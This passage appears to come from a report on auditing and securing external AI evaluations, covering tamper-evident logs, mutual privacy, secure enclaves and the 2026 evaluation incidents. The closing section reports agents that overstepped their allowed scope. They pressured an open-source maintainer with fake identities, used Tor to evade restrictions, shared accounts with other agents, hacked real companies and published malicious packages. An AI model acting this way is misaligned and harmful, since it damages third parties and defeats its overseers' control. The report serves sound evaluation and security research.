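An engineer might lower the classifier's threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 halfway through the sample of harmful requests. With the invented error rates used earlier, the miss rate would be 6% before the change and 1% after. Testers who didn't know about the change would report about 3.5%, which is wrong for both settings. If every log entry records the threshold, they can split the sample and report the correct rate for each setting, and another team can repeat either half.

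*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation. It recommends that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change. Evaluators can copy these conditions from the log. If an access token is stolen, investigators can use the same log field to determine whether it opened a protected or an unprotected model.

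### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash can serve as a log entry's fingerprint, just as it can for a test question. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i* − 1), *e*(*i*))

Here *e*(*i*) is entry number *i*, *h*(*i*) is its fingerprint and H is the hash function that computes it. A toy function can show the effect. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The four entries below are the scores, in hundredths, of a tester's original request and three rewordings. The chain starts from 0. Someone then changes the second score from 81 to 31, so that a blocked request looks like one that got through.

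| Entry | Original score | Original fingerprint | Score after the edit | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 092 | 92 | 092 |
| 2 | 81 | 725 | 31 | 675 |
| 3 | 66 | 141 | 66 | 791 |
| 4 | 53 | 040 | 53 | 590 |

The third and fourth scores are the same as before, but their fingerprints have changed. Anyone who wrote down the original final fingerprint, 040, can tell that someone has altered the log.

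The toy function is easy to cheat, because changing the second score to 77 and the third to 94 still gives a final fingerprint of 040. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The idea is much older than AI agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

Hash chains need very little computing time or storage. In tests with simulated agents, Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. At that rate, the 22,000 queries of the ten-day test would need about one second of computing and 11 megabytes of storage. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that chained recording took 93 times as long as adding plain entries to a list, but its software still handled about 44,600 events a second.

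### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

Checking one entry in a hash chain requires recomputing every fingerprint from that entry to the end. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The software computes a fingerprint for each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until only one is left, called the root.

In a log of four entries, its keeper can prove that entry 2 is in the log by supplying the fingerprint of entry 1 and the combined fingerprint of entries 3 and 4. The checker computes the fingerprint of entry 2, combines it with that of entry 1, combines the result with the fingerprint of entries 3 and 4, and compares the answer with the root.

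Each round of pairing halves the number of fingerprints, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries takes 20 rounds to reach the root. The keeper supplies one fingerprint for each round, which makes the proof 20 fingerprints long, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Doubling the size of the log adds only one more fingerprint, and a log of the ten-day test's 22,000 queries needs 15.

A developer could use such a proof to show a regulator one disputed entry without handing over the rest of the log. *Right to History* (2026) describes the best-known use of the method, Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

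### What matching fingerprints cannot prove

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it was false or incomplete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with aider, a program that runs a coding agent and records its work. They altered aider to omit the model's reply in 14 runs and to add a made-up sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check.

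Software can also leave unintended gaps in the record. Dai and colleagues ran another such program, SWE-agent, as released, and in 19 of 28 runs with one model its record lacked tool calls that the model had made. The program had rejected these calls, for example because the model sent several at once, and it recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. An evaluator who used such a record to count an agent's attempts to leave the test network might undercount them.

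Someone who controls the whole log can also rewrite it. In the toy example, they could change the score, recompute the later fingerprints and present 590 as the correct final value. They could also cut off the last hundred entries, and the rest would still match each other.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the final entry, because no later fingerprint depends on that entry. It also caught none of the forks, in which someone shows two versions of a log to different people. The system caught every fork once it compared the logs with fingerprints stored elsewhere.

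A log also doesn't prove who made a request. The system attributes a request to tester B because it carried tester B's token, and a thief with that token would produce the same entry. NIST suggests comparing audit records with records of physical access, which might show that tester B was not in the office at the time.

Zhao and colleagues give a short proof that fingerprints cannot make a log complete. If testers send an unapproved query and their software leaves it out of the log, the log is identical to the one they would have produced by sending only the approved queries. Nobody can therefore conclude from the log that every query had approval.

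The claim that every query was approved is easier to refute than to support. One authentic query with no match in a complete list of approvals refutes it. To support it, an auditor needs a record that would have shown any unapproved query, such as the log of a gateway that every request must pass through. In the ten-day test, the endpoint's log could show any unapproved query to the classifier, but not access through another route into the developer's systems.

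### Outside copies, second logs and signatures

To prevent either log from being rewritten, the developer and the evaluator can send each other their latest fingerprints every hour. If either later changes an older entry, its log will no longer match the fingerprint the other holds. Changes to entries from the last hour could still go undetected.

They could also give the fingerprints to someone else. *NovaFabric* adds a trusted timestamp to each record, in which an outside service signs a statement that the fingerprint existed at a certain time. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish fingerprints on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about 50 cents for the ten-day test. They acknowledge that a simpler service may be better when both sides can agree on one beforehand. A developer and an evaluator already have to agree on the terms of access, so they probably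 don't need a blockchain.

None of this helps with events that nobody logged. A second party has to keep its own log to catch those. Dai and colleagues kept a separate record of the messages passing between the model and the program that ran it, and compared the two records in both directions. In one set of runs, they fixed all their rules before the records existed, and the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 clean records, although the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

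People and AI models were much worse at detecting altered records when they had only one record to read instead of two to compare. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, judging by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

In the ten-day test, the developer can log each query at the endpoint, and the evaluator can log it on the computer that sent it. If the developer has 22,000 queries and the evaluator has 21,940, the extra 60 need an explanation. They might come from a stolen token, or from a tester who ran a program outside the logging software. Queries that appear only in the evaluator's log may have failed on the way, or they may be missing from the developer's log because of a fault there.

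Both logs should store the same unique ID for each request. Without it, the two sides would have to match entries by time, which is unreliable when a program sends several requests a second or their clocks are out of sync.

Signed requests prevent the developer from inventing a query and blaming it on a tester. Each tester's device signs requests with a private key that the developer never receives, so the developer can check a signature but cannot create one. The signature also makes it hard for the tester to deny having sent the query, a property NIST calls non-repudiation (AU-10).

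A signature identifies a key, not the person using it, and malicious software on an unlocked laptop could get its own requests signed. Requiring the tester to touch a physical key would help with rare actions, such as opening a helpful-only model, but it would be impractical for actions repeated 2,500 times a day.

### Storage, retention and review

Neither the testers nor the engineers who run the endpoint should be able to change the log of the testers' work. In its AU-9 controls, NIST warns that privileged users may interfere with logging when they are the subject of an audit. It suggests storing the log on a physically separate system, or on media that the hardware can write to only once, such as a recordable disc. A USB drive with a write-protection switch does not qualify, because someone can flip the switch back. NIST also suggests requiring two people to approve any deletion.

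The two sides should decide beforehand what happens if logging fails. Under AU-5, organisations should alert someone. It also lists further responses, from overwriting the oldest records to shutting the system down. With a helpful-only model, the safest choice is to stop the test, because nobody could later show how the testers used the model during the gap. If the failure interrupts a set of harmless questions to the public model, the team can run them again.

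NIST leaves the retention period blank (AU-11). Dangerous prompts and answers should probably be deleted sooner than the scores and settings, but deleting whole entries would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a chain that covers a fingerprint of the sensitive text instead of the text itself, so the software can erase the text, keep the entry and add a record of the erasure. Nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint, so before erasing it the evaluator should make sure that no one will need to grade the answers again.

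NIST also lets each organisation decide how often to review its logs and who receives the findings (AU-6). For a ten-day test, software could compare the two logs every night, and a security officer on each side could look into any mismatch the next morning. After the test, someone who took no part in it should review the whole trail. At the developer, the reviewer could be one of the internal auditors that Gomez and colleagues propose, who would report to the board. If the evaluator does not want the developer to read its prompts, another organisation could do the review, which NIST allows.

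A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of the 22,000 queries would need about 61 hours. Checking a random sample of 300 would take less than an hour and give a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty entry if 1% of them are faulty. The sample would probably miss a theft that involved only ten queries, so the software still has to compare every entry.

### How the log protects the evaluator

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an outside assessment. During the ten-day test, a developer might refuse access to a helpful-only model, lower the daily query limit or replace the classifier. If the log records these events, the evaluator can show why it answered only some of its questions. For example, if the developer's servers were down for two of the eight search days, the log would show why the team made only 15,000 of its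 planned 20,000 attempts.

The evaluator needs its own copy of the audit trail, because a developer that refused a request might not want to keep the record. Refusals made by phone or chat aren't captured in the endpoint's log, so both sides should record them in a shared register.

A log can also help an evaluator answer an accusation of leaking. If a jailbreak appears on a public forum on day five and the testers first found it on day eight, the leak probably did not come from them. A complete list of runs also makes selective reporting harder, because readers can check what was left out. Charnock and colleagues worry about developers who publish only their best runs, but an evaluator could just as easily publish only the most alarming ones.

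### Linking a result to the model that produced it

Even a complete log may depend on the developer's word that the model tested was the one named in the log. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that removes some of this dependence. The developer loads the model into a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer, and the evaluator loads the test program and the questions. The enclave runs the test and computes fingerprints of all three. The hardware then signs a statement linking these fingerprints to the result, and the system publishes the statement in a public log so that anyone can check that the result came from those files.

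Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. They had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory, and they compared the enclave with an ordinary processor and with a graphics processor running the uncompressed model:

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
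| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much per token as the ordinary processor without it, and about 48 times as much as the graphics processor, based on the prices in the paper's table. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 21.7, but that compares the ordinary processor without the enclave to the graphics processor. The loss of accuracy comes mainly from compressing the model and shortening the text it could handle at once.

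At these speeds, the prototype would be too slow for the ten-day test. If each of the 22,000 queries produced a 300-token answer, one enclave would need about 41 days, while the graphics processor would need nine hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to perhaps five times, but they have not measured this. The largest models also need several graphics processors at once, which the enclave technology they describe did not support.

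The method suits the 1,506 sample questions better than the search for a jailbreak. The evaluator has to load the program and questions before the run, but human testers looking for a jailbreak invent new attacks as they go. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon for this prototype.

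## How can developer and evaluator keep their secrets from each other?

An evaluator may want to hide its test questions from the developer whose model it is testing. A developer that reads the questions could train on them, and its next model might pass the test without being any safer. The developer also has secrets, such as the model's weights, and some tests require access to them.

### What each side wants to hide

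Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list the secrets on each side. Developers guard their models' weights, architecture (internal structure) and training methods because competitors could copy them. They guard the details of classifiers and other safeguards because attackers could use them. A developer might also have less respectable motives, such as hiding its training data to avoid copyright claims, or staying vague about which version it submitted for testing so that it can sell a different one.

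Evaluators keep their questions and scoring methods secret. Some questions would be dangerous to reveal, for instance if a government institute used classified knowledge of weapons to write them. Others are harmless, but are no longer a valid test of a model that has trained on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence that questions from published tests had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. A developer can pick up published questions from the internet by accident, so the finding does not show that any developer has trained on questions an evaluator sent it in confidence.

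A developer that knew the questions could also cheat on purpose. It could train its model to hide its abilities on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel, and made the emission controls work properly only during the test. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is happening and controls the system throughout.

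### The case for mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with sets. Write *P*(D) for the information the developer wants to keep private and *R*(E) for the information the evaluator requires from the developer. *P*(E) and *R*(D) are the same sets in the other direction. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

*P*(D) ∩ *R*(E) ≠ ∅ and *P*(E) ∩ *R*(D) ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. For example, an evaluator looking for sandbagging may need the model's activations, which the developer wants to protect because they could help someone reconstruct the model.

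The developer needs assurance that the testers are staying within the agreed scope, but it rarely needs the test questions themselves. Reading the testers' prompts is the easiest way to get this assurance. A method that gave the developer the same assurance without showing it the prompts would satisfy both sides.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that an evaluation is hard to trust without mutual privacy, and that existing methods mostly protect the developer. Evaluators usually send their prompts through the developer's API, where the developer can read them. Some developers offer customers "zero data retention", a promise to store nothing, but it is unclear whether evaluators get these terms or could verify compliance. The makers of the ARC-AGI test therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. Evaluators also have little bargaining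 power, because a developer that dislikes their conditions can refuse the evaluation.

One objection to hiding prompts from the developer is that it then can't spot misuse. Suppose a thief uses a tester's token to ask a helpful-only model ten questions about malicious software. Without the text, the developer sees only ten queries of ordinary length from a valid account. The objection is strong for a helpful-only model but much weaker for the public version, which the thief could have used anyway.

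Another reply is that secrecy makes tests worse. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who read the final report of an audit by METR (then called ARC) and realised that they could have helped find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that the developer could instead give evaluators more information about the model. The evaluators might then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would stay more independent. The developer could also explain before the test how to get the best performance from the model, without seeing the questions.

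### Compromises that rely on promises

Developers and evaluators can choose from several arrangements between full logging and none:

| Arrangement | What the developer can review | What the evaluator must trust | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Times, accounts, query counts and classifier scores | The developer keeps no text | Misuse will change these figures |
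| Sealed log | The text, but only after an agreed event | The server seals the text and keeps no other copy | Misuse will set off one of the agreed events |
| Delayed review | All the text, for example after 90 days | The developer does not look early | Misuse can wait 90 days |
| Trusted third party | The third party's report | The third party will not leak the questions | The third party will protect the model and report misuse |
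| No retention | Nothing once the model has answered | The developer really deletes everything, including backups | The evaluator monitors its own staff |

In all these arrangements, unless a third party runs the model, the developer's computers hold the evaluator's prompts in readable form at least briefly, because a model on an ordinary server can't read encrypted text. The developer promises not to keep or look at the prompts, but the evaluator can't check. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such promises and contracts have long kept outside test prompts confidential at Google. But even an honest developer could, for example, accidentally save the prompts in an error report that later ends up in a training set.

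In a sealed log, the server encrypts each prompt and splits the key between the developer and the evaluator, so neither can open the log alone. They agree beforehand which events oblige them to combine their halves of the key. These might include a login from an unknown device or a jailbreak from the test appearing on a public forum.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for verifying how someone uses AI computers, contains a related scheme. One side keeps the readable records and gives the second side only signed fingerprints of them. The second side can later demand a random sample of the records and check them against the fingerprints in a secure environment.

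An evaluator could keep its prompts secret this way if its software added a secret random number to each prompt before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise the developer could guess likely questions, compute their fingerprints and look for matches. Random selection would probably miss a theft involving only a few queries.

Delayed review suits questions that the evaluator will use only once. An evaluator that wants to repeat the same test on next year's model would lose the secrecy of its questions after 90 days.

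A third party could run the test on its own computers, using the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. *TRUCE* (2024) points out that both sides then rely on this third party to keep the model and the questions secret. Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist because they would lose some control over the evaluation. Holding copies of both secrets would also make the third party an attractive target for thieves.

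If an evaluator only puts a fixed set of questions to a public model, the developer can probably agree to keep no logs, because misuse of that access would do little extra harm. With a helpful-only model, the developer has a good reason to insist on a sealed log or a third party.

### How other fields share secrets

In American patent cases, one company may have to show its source code to experts hired by a rival. Under the model protective order of the federal court for Northern California, the experts read the code in a secured room, on a secured computer without internet access. They can request printouts of limited portions for court papers but may not otherwise copy the code. Their side must keep a record of everyone who has inspected it.

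An outside evaluator could read a developer's code in a room like the "clean room" that Gomez and colleagues propose for auditors. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes on-site work as preferred for deep evaluations but unfeasible for now.

Statistical agencies let researchers analyse confidential records without taking them away. At Britain's Office for National Statistics, researchers must be accredited and have each project approved. They work inside the agency's secure system and can't download the data. Before any table or chart leaves the system, staff check that nobody could use it to identify a person or business. These rules protect the agency's data but not the researcher's secrets, so an evaluator that wants to hide its questions from the developer would need further safeguards.

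Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator decides whether researchers get access to internal data from a very large online platform or search engine. Researchers apply to a national authority, the Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and they must publish the results free of charge. The platform has 15 days to object, for example because the data would reveal trade secrets, and must then propose another way to provide access. The regulator decides whether to change the request.

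By contrast, a company that shares data voluntarily can refuse any question. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers studied the video platform Dailymotion through software from OpenMined, a non-profit. Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave the researchers made-up data with the same structure. The researchers used the made-up data to write their code, then sent the code to Dailymotion with an explanation of its purpose. Dailymotion reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

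The researchers never saw the real data, which avoided a long legal review. But Dailymotion saw their code and could have rejected their question. Beers and Toner note that companies have had this right in every use of OpenMined's system so far, and suggest that legislation could require them to accept important research.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave replaces some of these promises with technical checks. Suppose an evaluator wants to test a developer's biology classifier on 753 harmful requests that the developer has not seen. The description below follows Trask, Messing and colleagues.

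One side starts an enclave, usually on a rented computer. The chip creates a new encryption key, uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and destroys the key when the enclave shuts down. An administrator who copies the memory gets only unreadable data. The side that rents the computer can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.

Before sending anything, both sides check what the enclave is running, a process called remote attestation. The computer takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, from the operating system up to the test program. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it, and the manufacturer's certificate confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip. Each side also sends the enclave a random number that must appear in the report,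 so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report includes a key that the enclave has just created, which each side uses to set up an encrypted connection to that specific enclave.

A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows what the software behind it does. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the source code and ensuring that everyone who builds it gets exactly the same file. The evaluator, or an expert it trusts, can then read the code, build it and compare fingerprints.

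The developer now uploads its classifier and the evaluator uploads its 753 requests. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved. Approval is simple if each side can read all the code, but the developer's code for running a model may itself be a trade secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. For example, a hidden part could multiply two tables of numbers, but the enclave would reject one that opened a network connection.

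The two sides also approve what leaves the enclave and who receives it. If the only output is the number of misses, there are 754 possible results, so the output carries less than ten bits of information and reveals almost nothing about the classifier or the questions. The enclave then erases its contents and shuts down.

However, if the classifier misses 15 requests, the developer will want to see them, not just the count, so that it can fix the fault. The evaluator must then either hand over those requests and write new ones, or keep them secret and leave the developer to find the fault itself.

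### What the pilots tested

OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic tried this in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's own, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of UK AISI's confidential data. They ran the test in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 (a graphics processor for AI work) in Microsoft's cloud.

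The participants took 28 minutes and 3 seconds on a single call to agree on the test, approve it and run it. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a shared computation and enforce the agreement, but not whether either would trust the system with a real secret. UK AISI could see the model's architecture and, according to Beers and Toner, Anthropic could see the evaluation code. Beers and Toner nevertheless write that the "foundational research challenges have already been addressed". They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined lists among the early funders of its software.

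In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in which both sides had real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two outside bodies evaluated the model in turn. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in the local context. According to OpenMined, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

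AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them, so more than a final score left the enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues do not report the scores or the number of prompts. Their paper is evidence that the organisations completed the process, but outsiders can't use it to judge how well the evaluation worked.

The protection also had gaps, which Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge. AVERI could not inspect all the code, because removing Google's proprietary code from the software that ran Gemini would have taken too much engineering, and the approved-list check did not cover all of it either. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system builds, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

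These gaps matter because in this pilot AVERI was hiding its prompts from Google, which owned the model, provided the cloud and checked the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together against them. Intel and NVIDIA made the hardware, so AVERI was better protected than it would have been through an ordinary API. But it still had to trust that Google's hidden code did not copy the prompts. An independent cloud provider and an independent attestation service would remove part of that dependence.

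### A design for looking inside the model

Both pilots tested models by sending them prompts. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a system for evaluators who need to study a model's internal computations, which they might do to find an ability that the model suppresses during tests or dangerous knowledge that the developer tried to remove.

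The design starts with an enclave and adds an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, a standard set of tools that gives evaluators analytical signals from inside the model without exposing its raw parameters. An egress pipeline controls the data that leaves and limits how much an evaluator could extract. The paper also includes a formal threat model and three ways to deploy the system, each dividing trust differently between the parties.

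The paper's abstract says the pipeline "bounds extraction risk" but gives no figure for the bound. As an invented example of how one could work, suppose a model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, or 2 terabytes, and each of its 100 layers produces 10,000 two-byte activations for every token. Exporting all the activations for 1,000 answers of 300 tokens would release 600 gigabytes, which might help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

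The evaluator could instead run a probe inside the enclave. A probe is a small program that reads the activations and estimates, for instance, how likely the model is to be sandbagging. If it gives each answer a score from 1 to 100, the 1,000 scores contain at most about 830 bytes. To smuggle out all the weights through these scores, a dishonest evaluator would have to rig the probe and repeat the test about 2.4 billion times.

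Limiting the quantity of output does not protect small secrets. A classifier's threshold fits into two bytes, and a few sentences could describe a valuable training method. Somebody has to check what the outputs mean as well as how large they are, much as a statistical agency's staff check each table. The evaluator has the opposite worry, that a developer who controls the pipeline might hold back embarrassing results.

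The ICML system is still a proposal. Its paper describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but says the instrumentation layer needs to be built and tested, and suggests a small pilot facility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same gap more generally between possible and existing secure auditing systems.

### The limits of enclaves

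Computing costs may be manageable. The prototype from Schnabl and colleagues was expensive mainly because its enclave ran on an ordinary processor. Both OpenMined pilots used a graphics processor with a built-in enclave. Their reports cite an overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from earlier published work, and neither pilot measured it.

Larger models will be harder to keep secret. The Gemini pilot used one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the hypothetical trillion-parameter model would need at least 25 of them just to hold its weights. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors could then reveal details of the model. The choice of hardware also indicates the model's size, because a model that runs on one such processor is probably not very large. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, says that developers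 may regard the size of a model's weights as highly sensitive.

Attestation can also miss changes to data that the fingerprints do not cover. The security company Trail of Bits audited the enclave system that WhatsApp uses for AI features, and its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers never to trust such data. For example, if the fingerprints cover the test program but not the settings file that specifies where to send the results, someone could change the address in that file without changing the attestation report.

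In 2025, researchers demonstrated physical attacks that could extract secrets from enclaves on modern server hardware, although Trask, Messing and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not read an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory. Who can enter the building therefore matters, and neither side should rely on the chip alone. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal from MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, treats guards, access controls and inspections as a prerequisite.

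Enclaves also take up people's time. In the 2024 pilot, people spent nearly 27 of the 28 minutes coordinating, even though the test was simple and everyone was on the same call. If an evaluator changed its code 20 times during a test and each change took as long to approve, both sides would spend about nine hours on approvals. Without a shared call, each approval might take until the next day.

Exploratory work is the hardest to fit into this process, because testers can't ask for approval of an experiment they haven't thought of yet. For a jailbreak search, the two sides could approve a program that accepts any prompt the testers type and returns the model's answer. The testers could then try new attacks without getting approval for each one.

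The same program could include a monitor, which would partly answer the objection that a developer who can't see the prompts can't spot misuse. The monitor would check every prompt inside the enclave, and the developer would learn only that a session had left the agreed subject. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* argues more generally that enclaves can support monitoring without giving up privacy. Both sides would have to approve the monitor's code. Because the monitor would make mistakes, like any other classifier, they could send its alarms to a third party, who would read the flagged session and decide whether the developer needed to see it.

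This would not help researchers who study a model's internals, because they often write new analysis code after each result. The two sides could approve a set of standard tools in advance, as proposed in the ICML design, and researchers could combine them freely. If a researcher needed a measurement the tools did not offer, the developer would have to review new code and could learn from it what the researcher was looking for.

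## What did the evaluation incidents of 2026 show?

Between January and July 2026, AI models under test attacked real organisations, some during a UK AISI evaluation and others in test environments that Irregular had built. The models had internet access, which UK AISI had opened on purpose and Irregular had left open by mistake. No one had stolen a credential, and the testers had permission to run the tests. The RUSI taskforce had concentrated on hostile people and human error, whereas the models themselves carried out these attacks.

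### The open connection at UK AISI

UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. A cyber range is a simulated network on which agents practise attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs by seven models. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol took part, each agent had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The prompt listed the networks the agent could attack and several systems that were off limits.

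UK AISI had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure the models' full ability. It also gave the agents internet access, because a human attacker would download tools. It did not tell them what else they could or could not do online.

In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that UK AISI had not approved. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Most came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages to real people. An agent left public notes offering other agents the use of its accounts, and later agents found and used those accounts. Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public,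 and made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. OpenAI says this set-up did not work and that there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

UK AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several incidents came close to causing it and that preventing it depended more on alert people than on technical barriers. None of the agents broke out of the virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems.

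Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs, Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and because in some runs a faulty prompt made it look as if the task could not be done without going out of scope. Other agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed.

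On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team started reading the agent's work within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The response was fast, but the activity had started three days earlier. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the open-source project. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, the alert might have come much later.

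OpenAI says UK AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after the discovery. An earlier warning would have let the company check whether other evaluators were using the same configuration.

### The unsealed network at Irregular

Irregular's test environment was supposed to have no internet connection. By mid-August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had reached the internet from it and broken into somebody else's systems.

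Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website. The model had been looking for a flag on a fictional company's network, but the company's name matched a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real site, then found credentials and used them to operate it. When OpenAI published its statement, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data and was still investigating.

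*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real systems from Irregular's environment. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its tests had escaped through an unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

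In four of these runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded the target was real.

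The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases of similar severity.

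Meta has said the least. In a statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the company blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. Unnamed sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. According to Ticong's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Meta planned to publish more once it had established the facts.

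Irregular published its own findings in August. It argued that the public disclosures all traced back to one issue in a single evaluation scenario, so they were not separate incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the company did not give the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not make several break-ins one incident. He has a point, because Anthropic's cases alone involved different victims and attack methods.

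Woodward also noticed that Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, the real domain not being widely known, and the possibility that somebody registers a domain after a test has been designed. Irregular's plan to recheck its environments continuously would fully address only the last. A simpler precaution is to give fictional companies addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. However, a model might then recognise the target as fictional.

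| | UK AISI's test | OpenAI's model at Irregular | Anthropic's models at Irregular | Meta's model at Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the access | UK AISI | Irregular | Anthropic, using Irregular's environment | Irregular |
| Safeguards off | Cyber classifiers | Some safeguards reduced | Classifiers and misuse monitoring; safety training stayed in place | Not stated in early August |
| Network rule | Internet allowed | No internet, but open by mistake | No internet, but open by mistake | Internet open by mistake |
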